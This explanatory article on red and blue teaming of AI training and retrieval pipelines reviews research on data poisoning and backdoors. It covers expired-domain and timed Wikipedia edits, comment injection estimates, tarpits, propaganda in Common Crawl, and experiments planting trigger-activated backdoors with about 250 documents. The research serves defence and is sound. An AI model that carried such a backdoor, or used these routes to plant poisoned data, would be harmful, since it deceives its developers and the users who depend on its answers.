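# Red Teaming and Blue Teaming of AI Data Pipelines

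## The data pipeline and the two teams

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from text written by people and programs. That text reaches the model through a data pipeline, the steps that take data from its source to a model: collection, text extraction, filtering, labelling or generation, storage, training and retrieval. Anyone who can change the data in the pipeline may be able to change what the model does. Organisations can test for this with two groups. A red team is an authorised group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, which for a data pipeline mostly means putting adversarial data into it under controlled conditions. A blue team protects the system, detects attacks and repairs the weaknesses they expose.

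### From a web page to a model

Suppose a cycling enthusiast publishes a page on adjusting brakes, and readers leave comments below it. Most AI companies disclose too little about their pipelines for an outsider to say what happens to the page next. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the institute released with the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. A page like this one could have gone through every step of the Olmo 3 pipeline.

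The site's owner controls the page at first and decides whether strangers may write on it. If they may, a commenter with no other access can add a paragraph. Control then passes to whoever runs the crawler, the program that visits pages and copies them. For Olmo 3's web text that was Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes its copies of the web for anyone to use. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how an outsider could exploit this chain. They stress how little of it such an attacker controls. The attacker can place text but cannot choose which pages the crawler visits or what the developers later keep. However, the crawler copies whatever the page contains when it visits, so a change can remain in the copy even if the owner reverses it a week later.

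Next the developers extract plain text from the page's code and drop the menus and layout. As Graf and colleagues point out, current pipelines do not distinguish a page's main content from fragments that users submitted, so the enthusiast's advice and a stranger's comment become one document that no longer shows who wrote what.

Filtering then removes most pages. The Olmo 3 developers began with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules about web addresses, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier scored each remaining document for quality. The developers then sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality levels and drew different amounts from each. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mix, roughly one in eighty of those at the start. The developers control all of these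 steps, as does anyone who gains write access to their storage or code.

Some ordinary design choices here would interest a red team. When documents were nearly identical, the developers kept the most recently crawled one, so a slightly altered later copy could displace the original. The best documents in a topic could appear up to seven times in the mix, and anything planted in them would be repeated too. The quality classifier learned to recognize good text partly from public collections of questions, answers and chat logs compiled by other people. Graf and colleagues note that filters of this type judge whole documents and were never meant to catch attacks. A competent page on brakes with one false sentence should score about as well as the accurate version.

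The remaining data goes into pretraining, the first, large training run on general data. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A shorter run followed on 100 billion selected tokens, much of it text that other models had written or rewritten. For one component, the developers used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rewrite mathematical web pages, so the exact wording depended on a system they had not built.

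The next stage is fine-tuning, further training on smaller, chosen datasets. The Olmo 3 developers used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then problems with a reward for good solutions. New people also become involved at this stage. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that developers may deliberately gather instructions and feedback from many people, and that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and deploy it (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

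The brake page can also reach the model after training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Anyone who can edit the page or the document store can change the answer the same day without altering the model.

### Poisoning, backdoors, provenance and policy

Data poisoning means adding or altering data so that a model trained on it, or a system that retrieves it, behaves as an attacker wants. For example, someone might attempt it by posting comments across the web that praise one car maker over its rival, hoping that a future model will recommend that brand. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for training data and classify tampering with retrieved documents as "indirect prompt injection". Readers who compare figures across papers need to check which definition each paper uses.

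A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In an image-recognition example from Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker poisons a model so that it assigns a label of the attacker's choosing to any picture containing the trigger, a square of white pixels. The model can work normally on other pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test reveals little.

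Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Some of the scientific papers in Olmo 3's mix came from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, whose compilers had taken them from an earlier dataset, RedPajama. A provenance record would list both datasets, with dates, and could include a signed statement for each step.

A usage policy sets out who may use data, for what, for how long and under what licence or consent. The Olmo 3 developers tested a mathematics dataset that carried extra licence restrictions because its makers had generated it with Meta's Llama models, so they produced their own version with Qwen3. Genuine, unpoisoned data can also break a usage policy. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, name a real bank statement that turns up in a crawl as a document that no language model should train on.

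### Where the two teams come from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian army tabletop war game, which it dates to 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency (NSA) began using red teams to assess classified systems.

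In 1997, an NSA red team attacked U.S. computer systems in a Pentagon exercise called Eligible Receiver. The Los Angeles Times (1999), in *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*, reported that the team of about 30 specialists needed less than three months to get into computers that controlled electrical grids in several major cities, networks that directed emergency calls, and the Pentagon's National Military Command Center.

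The official definitions still reflect such exercises. NIST's glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes a red team as authorised to emulate an adversary. Its job includes demonstrating both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. The companion entry, *blue team*, describes defending over a significant period, in realistic operating conditions, under rules that a neutral "white team" referees. The long period suits data pipelines, since months can pass between somebody planting a record and a developer training on it.

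*Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) was an early attempt to apply these roles to machine learning. It adapts the InfoSec Color Wheel, a scheme from computer security. A yellow team builds and deploys the model, a red team attacks it and lists the exploits that work, and a blue team devises defences for the builders to implement. Three teams named for mixed colours connect the first three. The orange team teaches builders how attackers operate, the purple team turns each attack into a defensive strategy, and the green team builds those strategies into the models and datasets.

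Kalin and colleagues ran no experiments, and they treated datasets mainly as something to choose and construct carefully, not as the end of a long supply chain. But they recognized that patching is difficult in machine learning, where a security patch "may look a lot like a new model". They also expected that some fixes would reduce performance too much, in which case the team should carry the attack forward as a known risk for a review board to consider.

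In practice, organisations rarely keep the two roles this separate. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming for generative AI, found that the same people or units often looked for weaknesses and then recommended the fixes.

### Testing the data and testing the finished model

Most of what the AI industry calls red teaming happens at the end of the pipeline, where testers type hostile prompts into a finished model and record any harmful or incorrect output. Vassilev and colleagues call the capability these testers need "query access". An attack on the pipeline needs what they call "training data control", the ability to insert or modify some of the training samples, and the attacker may never interact with the model.

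Planted training data also takes longer to have an effect than a hostile prompt, which works or fails within seconds. It has no visible effect until somebody trains a model on it, and a backdoor then stays hidden until its trigger appears. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, contrast this with ordinary software, where a flaw tends to result from a specific, isolated mistake such as a misconfigured access control, whereas a piece of data may do its damage only further down the pipeline. Hostile prompting is also a poor way to look for backdoors, because a sensible attacker picks a trigger that is rare in normal use, and testers would find it only by chance.

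Deleting a poisoned document from the dataset after training does not repair the model, because the document has already influenced its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to remove that influence. Exact unlearning means retraining without the document, from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. Approximate unlearning adjusts the parameters directly, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee that the influence is gone. Further training does not reliably remove it either. They cite research in which backdoors persisted through later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

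Retraining is expensive even for a mid-sized model. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million. A developer who wants to retrain without the poison also has to know which documents to leave out.

Sinha and colleagues emphasise that many weaknesses in trained models also have no known fix; researchers have spent over a decade studying images that fool classifiers and have made little progress on robustness. Still, an operator who learns of a hostile prompt can try to block it the same day, whereas nobody can write a filter for a trigger they have not found. Poisoned retrieval stores are easier to fix, because the system stops retrieving a bad document once the operator finds and deletes it.

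AI red teams and conventional cyber red teams can also each miss part of a data pipeline. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that are routine in computer security. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge. Others argue that AI flaws are different in kind and need their own disclosure centres and bug bounties. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers go for the weakest link, whatever its kind. Their reply seems right for data pipelines, because crawlers, storage and access rights are ordinary software, and an attacker who can write directly to the stored dataset may not need to get past the filters.

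Majumdar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by arguing that AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the system around them. They propose red-teaming seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. At the data stage, the red team should examine collection methods, storage practices, access controls, the tracking of lineage (the data's history through successive versions) and how the organisation manages data over its lifetime. Besides poisoning, they warn that attackers can re-identify people in supposedly anonymous datasets, that harmless datasets can become revealing in combination, and that relying on an outside source can create a single point of failure. They also propose that a dedicated blue team work alongside the red team until the system is retired.

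They argue for this without measurements, and they concede that security practice may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. The list is also so broad that a team that accepted all of it would have trouble saying when it had finished. It includes unrepresentative data and gradual shifts in the data over time, which can harm a model even when no adversary is involved.

For adversarial data the job narrows to three questions, each with its own measure:

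- Can bad data get in? The measure is the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempted injection ends up in the final training dataset.
- Does it change behaviour? Here the red team has to train a model on the data, or let a system retrieve it, and report the attack success rate: the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears.
- Does anyone notice it and remove it? The blue team's checks have a detection rate, the share of bad items they flag, and a false positive rate, the share of good items they flag by mistake.

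An attack has to get past all three. Poison that reliably changes a model in the laboratory is harmless if the filters drop it first, and a planted page that survives every filter may still be too diluted to affect the model. The false positive rate matters as much as the detection rate because the pools are so large. A check that wrongly flagged 1% of good documents would throw out about 97 million of the 9.7 billion that remained after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates.

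## How adversarial data gets in and what survives filtering

An outsider who wants text or images in a training dataset can buy an abandoned web domain, edit a shared page just before someone copies it, comment on other people's pages, or publish pages of their own. An insider can write to the dataset directly. These routes differ in what the attacker controls and for how long, and those differences largely determine how likely the attacker's data is to be included.

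### Expired domains and timed edits

Early data poisoning researchers usually assumed that the attacker could alter the training data, and studied how much damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could get the data in at all, and found two ways to do it.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. They leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so everyone who uses one has to download the images themselves. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and control what its addresses return, while the captions in the list stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different content. At 2023 prices, an attacker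 could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, for $60 a year. Older datasets were more exposed, but new ones could be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They tested the damage offline by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. This was enough to make the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

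The other way in, called frontrunning poisoning, relies on timing. Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random moment will rarely reach a training dataset. But Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and publishes regular snapshots instead, and the snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order. In most cases, Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. If a malicious edit is live at that moment, it stays in the snapshot even after volunteers revert it on the site.

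"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates from 18 months of editing records, without any test edits, that well-timed edits would get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers considered the 6.5% conservative, but they also expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep anyone from poisoning that much of Wikipedia. The figure is more useful as a rough chance that a single well-timed edit gets in.

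Six of the datasets now come with hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal a swapped image, though three datasets released after the research became public still lacked them. Carlini and colleagues also suggested that Wikipedia take its snapshots in random order, or delay each one to include later corrections. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch in time from 50% to 90%.

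Language models also train on a much wider range of pages than these attacks cover. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, while Common Crawl makes up 97%. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so someone who buys an expired domain today can change only future copies. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that anyone had carried out the expired-domain attack and found no attack. One domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was using it to serve advertisements.

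### Other people's pages, the attacker's own pages, and insiders

A comment gives an attacker little control, because the site's owner can delete it, hold it for moderation or require an account. But the attacker can post on thousands of unrelated sites with almost no money or effort, and the text appears within legitimate pages.

An attacker has far more room on their own website, where nobody moderates the content and they can publish any amount of text and leave it up for years. The difficulty is getting a crawler to collect it. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched Common Crawl for several known propaganda operations. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that in November 2024 the archive held 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. A year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab attributes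 this partly to the sites' setup, which gives crawlers a full directory of their pages.

Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, was much less successful at getting its content into the archive. Its pages load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl does not run JavaScript, so DFRLab's spot checks found archived pages without their text. This routine choice of web template kept most of the operation's output out of the archive, but press releases on the same domains got through because their text was in the page itself.

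Carlini and colleagues assume in their defences that dataset maintainers are honest, and they acknowledge that a malicious or compromised maintainer would break this assumption. An insider with write access, such as an employee or contractor, could add records after the last filter, and those records would almost certainly end up in the dataset. A red team therefore learns more about this route by testing access controls and change logs than by measuring what survives filtering.

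### Following a comment through the pipeline

Graf and colleagues used comments to develop HALFLIFE, a method for estimating the inclusion probability. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a page drawn from the crawl lets an outsider add text. P(captured) is the chance that text added to such a page survives crawling and plain-text extraction. P(not filtered) is the chance that the extracted document passes the developers' filters. Each probability after the first covers only pages that passed the previous steps, so multiplying the three gives the share of sampled pages that would carry poison into the dataset.

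To estimate P(injectable), the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from the newest Common Crawl release at the time for traces of comment systems in their code. To estimate the other two terms, they simulated the attack on stored copies of pages. They replaced real comments with question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through a text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3. After the rule-based filters, a language filter keeps only documents that a classifier rates as probably English, and the quality filter applies a different threshold for each topic.

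| Step | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 sampled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Document passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Document passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Document passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5%. Removing duplicates made no difference. The full calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

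Based on earlier work, Graf and colleagues assume that 250 poisoned documents in the dataset are enough to plant a backdoor. Dividing 250 by the inclusion probability gives about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 have a comment section. The attacker would therefore have to post about 6,300 comments, which Graf and colleagues consider well within reach of automated posting.

However, many of those comment sections do not let people post without an account. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 (23%) had forms that needed no account. If only those pages count as injectable, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%, and the attacker must search about 820,000 sampled pages to find enough open forms. The number of comments stays at about 6,300, assuming that pages with open forms survive the later steps as often as the rest.

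Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3. The comparison fairly shows how much of the crawl is exposed, but an attacker would have to comment on every eligible page to poison that much.

### What the filters respond to

The filters removed about 95% of the documents that carried a planted comment, but they would have removed most of those documents anyway. The pass rate was 5.5% for documents with a planted comment and 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

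They also tested whether an attacker could get more comments past the filters by changing the wording. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote comments containing false claims, defamation or confusing statements about a model's identity, then revised its approach over several rounds using feedback on which comments had survived. The survival rate did not significantly improve. One comment that passed every filter claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filters score whole pages, so an attacker probably gains little by rewording a few dozen words.

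In other attacks, the attacker supplies the whole document. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI have deployed against crawlers. Some are tarpits, programs that waste a crawler's time by serving it an endless maze of generated pages. In the study, 16.4% of tarpit output survived a public text-filtering pipeline. After a trivial formatting change that left the text just as worthless, 91.9% survived.

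A low survival rate for planted documents in one test is weak evidence that the filters recognised an attack. A blue team would want to find out why the filters removed each document, and rerun the test with the superficial features changed.

### Advertisements and rewriting

In the HALFLIFE calculation, programmatic advertising fails at P(captured), although it might seem an even better route than comments because automated exchanges place the advertiser's words on other people's sites, often without the site owner approving each ad.

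Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 Common Crawl pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the exchange chooses an advertisement only when a browser loads the page and runs its code, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run code. They found no text advertisements.

Some crawlers do run a page's code, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages with one. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of the ad units were separate embedded frames whose contents do not become part of the surrounding page's text. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but none of it was written by an advertiser; it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray fragments of code. They excluded sponsored articles and other ads that publishers insert themselves, because publishers keep control over these, so the finding does not extend to them.

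A comment that passes the filters may still be reworded, because developers increasingly have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose, as Olmo 3's did with mathematical pages. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in about 250 to 300 documents each and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents. Random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2%, and exact repetitions of a question, meant to teach a model to reveal its instructions, in 1.0%.

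The fourth kind paired harmful answers with a trigger. The harmful content survived rewriting in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A backdoor needs its trigger, so rewriting is a fairly strong defence against such backdoors. If planted comments survived at the same rate as the trigger, an attacker would need about 94,000 of them instead of 6,300. A false claim in fluent prose needs no trigger, and rewriting may even help it by removing signs that it began as a comment. Rewriting also protects only the documents that go through it.

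### Limits of the estimate, and possible fixes

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming users or systems. They checked that posting works on local copies of WordPress, which runs 85% of the pages with comments, using default settings that allowed anonymous comments. HALFLIFE therefore does not account for spam filters, moderators or hidden protection against bots, all of which would reduce P(injectable).

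The sample also overstates an attacker's chances in one respect, because every page in it was already in Common Crawl. A real attacker's comment may never be crawled, or a moderator may delete it before the crawler arrives. On the other hand, real attackers do not have to pick pages at random. They could improve their odds by choosing pages in English, since the English filter removed about 60% of the documents that reached it. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that developers make this kind of planning easier when they publish their data and filters. The estimate also covers only one set of filters and a public crawl, while large AI companies run their own crawlers and filters. I would use the 0.13% figure to compare routes and defences, but not to predict how a particular campaign would fare.

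Graf and colleagues propose fixes that lower different terms of the formula. Website owners can lower P(injectable) by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and moderating repetitive comments. Because WordPress is so common, a change to its defaults would reach most of the affected pages. Developers can lower P(captured) with a text extractor that recognises comments and drops them or filters them separately. They can lower P(not filtered) by marking down pages with open comment forms, or by comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added user text as riskier.

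Graf and colleagues did not test these fixes. Dropping comments looks the most dependable, but developers would lose a lot of useful discussion, and forum pages consist entirely of users' posts. Comparing crawls would flag every honest new comment along with the planted ones, so developers could use it only to select text for a closer check.

### Campaigns on the open web

People have begun to try this in practice. Reports of their efforts tend to mix up what a group intends, what a chatbot outputs after searching the web, and what a model has learned in training.

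Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, supplies links to a practically endless stream of faulty data, including code with logic errors, for sympathetic site owners to hide in their pages. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A member told The Register, a technology news site, that participants work for major US AI companies. If so, they are potential insiders, although the method they advertise needs no inside access.

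When Poison Fountain launched, nobody could say how many sites would join or whether AI companies would simply filter the material out. Zhang and colleagues have since tested its code samples against the public filters developed for StarCoder2, a code-writing model. They found fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples, but 93.6% of the code passed the filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source code from GitHub. The filters check licences, duplication, syntax and structure, but not whether a program is correct.

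Some of this material has also reached real archives. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three tarpit and poisoning-service addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. One tarpit page, captured in early 2025, was also in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. The count of 564 isn't comparable to the 250 documents in the backdoor research, because those 250 all taught a model the same response to the same trigger, whereas these tools produce assorted errors and nonsense. The page in FineWeb shows that this material can reach a pretraining dataset, but not whether it damages a model.

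The movement also looks smaller than its publicity suggests. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 Reddit posts from 25 communities and found 3,312 that discussed or proposed action against AI. Only 151 of these (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, not counting posts about image-altering tools such as Nightshade, which artists use to protect their work.

A Reddit group devoted to poisoning has had more visible success. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the group formed in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Posts claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, and for a time the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users the same claim. Reddit regards the group as clearly satirical and has taken no action against it.

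The timing suggests that the system read the false story on current web pages when someone asked a question, although AdNews describes the model as having absorbed it. The false answer appeared and apparently vanished within two and a half months of the supposed death, and a model that had learned the story in training would be much harder to correct. A media researcher at Monash University told AdNews that brands do something functionally similar when they try to influence AI answers about their products. This similarity makes it hard for a blue team to use intent to decide what counts as an attack.

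DFRLab considers it almost certain that the Pravda network aims to influence language models, and cites earlier investigations in which chatbots' web searches returned its content. It is unknown whether training on this content has affected any model. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, but its training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

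The same model did reproduce older propaganda when DFRLab gave it the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The article repeated a false claim about US-Ukrainian biological weapons laboratories.

The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that page at least 17 times in 2023. This is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but we can't tell from it whether the model would repeat the claim to someone who asked about Ukraine.

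DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab took this to mean that archived material does not always reach the training data, which is plausible because Meta filters its data. However, models mostly memorise text they have seen many times, so the model could have been trained on articles that appeared only once or twice and still be unable to reproduce them.

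The best evidence that outside text has changed models' answers concerns governments that publish openly and in huge quantities. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million state media articles extracted from FineWeb's collections. These articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, one of several languages with little other text online. Graf and colleagues expect covert poisoning to be easier in such languages too, because there is so little other text.

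Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced the effect of Chinese state media from dataset to model. In CulturaX, an open training dataset, 3.1 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched text from state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. They also gave an open model, Llama-2-13b, additional pretraining on this kind of material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Those documents came in a separate, final stage of training, so the same number scattered through ordinary pretraining might have less effect.

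Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers in different languages. Nine annotators, who did not know the purpose of each pairing, rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons.

Across 37 countries, models also gave answers more favourable to the government in the languages of places with less press freedom. Differences between languages could have other causes, such as what ordinary people feel free to write. In an article for Good Authority, the researchers concede that commercial models are too opaque for any one of their studies to prove the claim, so they rely on the combined evidence.

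## How much adversarial data changes a model

To find out how much poisoned data it takes to change a model, a red team has to train models on known amounts of it and measure the effect.

### Measuring dose and effect

The team needs to train at least two models on the same clean data with the same settings, adding poison to only one. Without the clean model, it could easily blame the poison for damage that the training itself caused. For example, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Its score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%. But the score of a comparison model fine-tuned without poison fell to 50%, so the poison cannot explain the drop.

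The team then repeats the training at several doses, preferably with more than one random seed, and takes three measurements at each dose:

- The attack success rate, on prompts that contain the trigger.
- Clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally.
- Near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which it behaves normally. If near misses also set off the backdoor, testers are more likely to stumble on it.

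The poisoned Llama model scored 96%, 100% and 93% on these, so it had learned a precise backdoor that ordinary use would not reveal.

A team can state the amount of adversarial data as a number of documents, a number of tokens or a share of the dataset. The choice matters because 250 documents are a far smaller share of a large dataset than of a small one.

### 250 documents

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number would be enough.

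The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds each time, for 72 models in all.

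A poisoned document started with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever it met the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that a model considers unlikely:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of N tokens, given the tokens before it. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They considered an attack successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

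At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The attack worked both when these made up 0.0035% of the training data, for the 600-million-parameter model, and when they made up 0.00016%, for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Anthropic, which ran the experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published curves that show when each model learned the behaviour. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after roughly 150 to 250. So although 250 was the smallest of the three amounts tested that worked, the threshold for the larger models may be not much above 100. The effect was also less uniform at 250 documents than at 500.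 With 250, the smallest model finished with an increase of about 240, around half that of the larger ones.

Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, because the model only has to stop making sense, not learn a particular output. It is also more a nuisance than a danger. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code. The largest dataset in the experiment was less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, so their inclusion probability was 100%.

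Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating evidence for separate steps of an attack as evidence for the whole. Graf and colleagues' estimate that about 6,300 web comments could plant a backdoor has this problem. They took the figure of 250 documents from an experiment where the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, but their own planted comments averaged only about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the final dataset and would have to post over 200,000 to get them there. Nobody has tested whether 250 very short documents are enough.

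### Other behaviours, and fine-tuning

In addition to the gibberish attack, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They started from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. They varied how often a training batch contained poisoned examples and how much of that batch was poisoned, so the overall share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training.

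However, the model needed more poisoned examples when they filled a large part of each batch. The researchers suggest that it has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and packing the examples into fewer batches means fewer updates. If they are right, an outsider would need fewer documents, because those documents would be scattered thinly across the training data.

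In fine-tuning, they tried a more harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted an equation to the results, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this equation, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other equations could fit the same data, so the equation's exact form means little. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result on the language-switching task. The attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

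The number of poisoned examples an attack needs still depends on how the developer trains the model. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate (the size of each update) and 90 at the lowest. The order of the training data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 20 were not enough, and the number needed rose with the number of clean examples that came before them. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

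In the Llama experiment, the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions unrelated to the backdoor. The examples that most directly opposed the backdoor, harmful requests followed by refusals, always equalled the poisoned examples in number. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data does not dilute a backdoor, but it did not test the effect of adding many more refusals.

### Whether the behaviour lasts

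A model keeps training after it sees a poisoned document, through the rest of pretraining and then fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean data, the attack success rate declined slowly. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In a related run, poisoning had lowered near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often the model behaves normally on inputs that resemble the trigger. Clean training restored that accuracy quickly, while the backdoor itself faded slowly. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find while it still works, because fewer similar inputs set it off.

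Clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced attack success to nearly zero. The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate below 30%, and longer training brought Pythia's close to zero. This test favours the blue team because the training data directly opposed the planted behaviour, which a blue team would not normally know.

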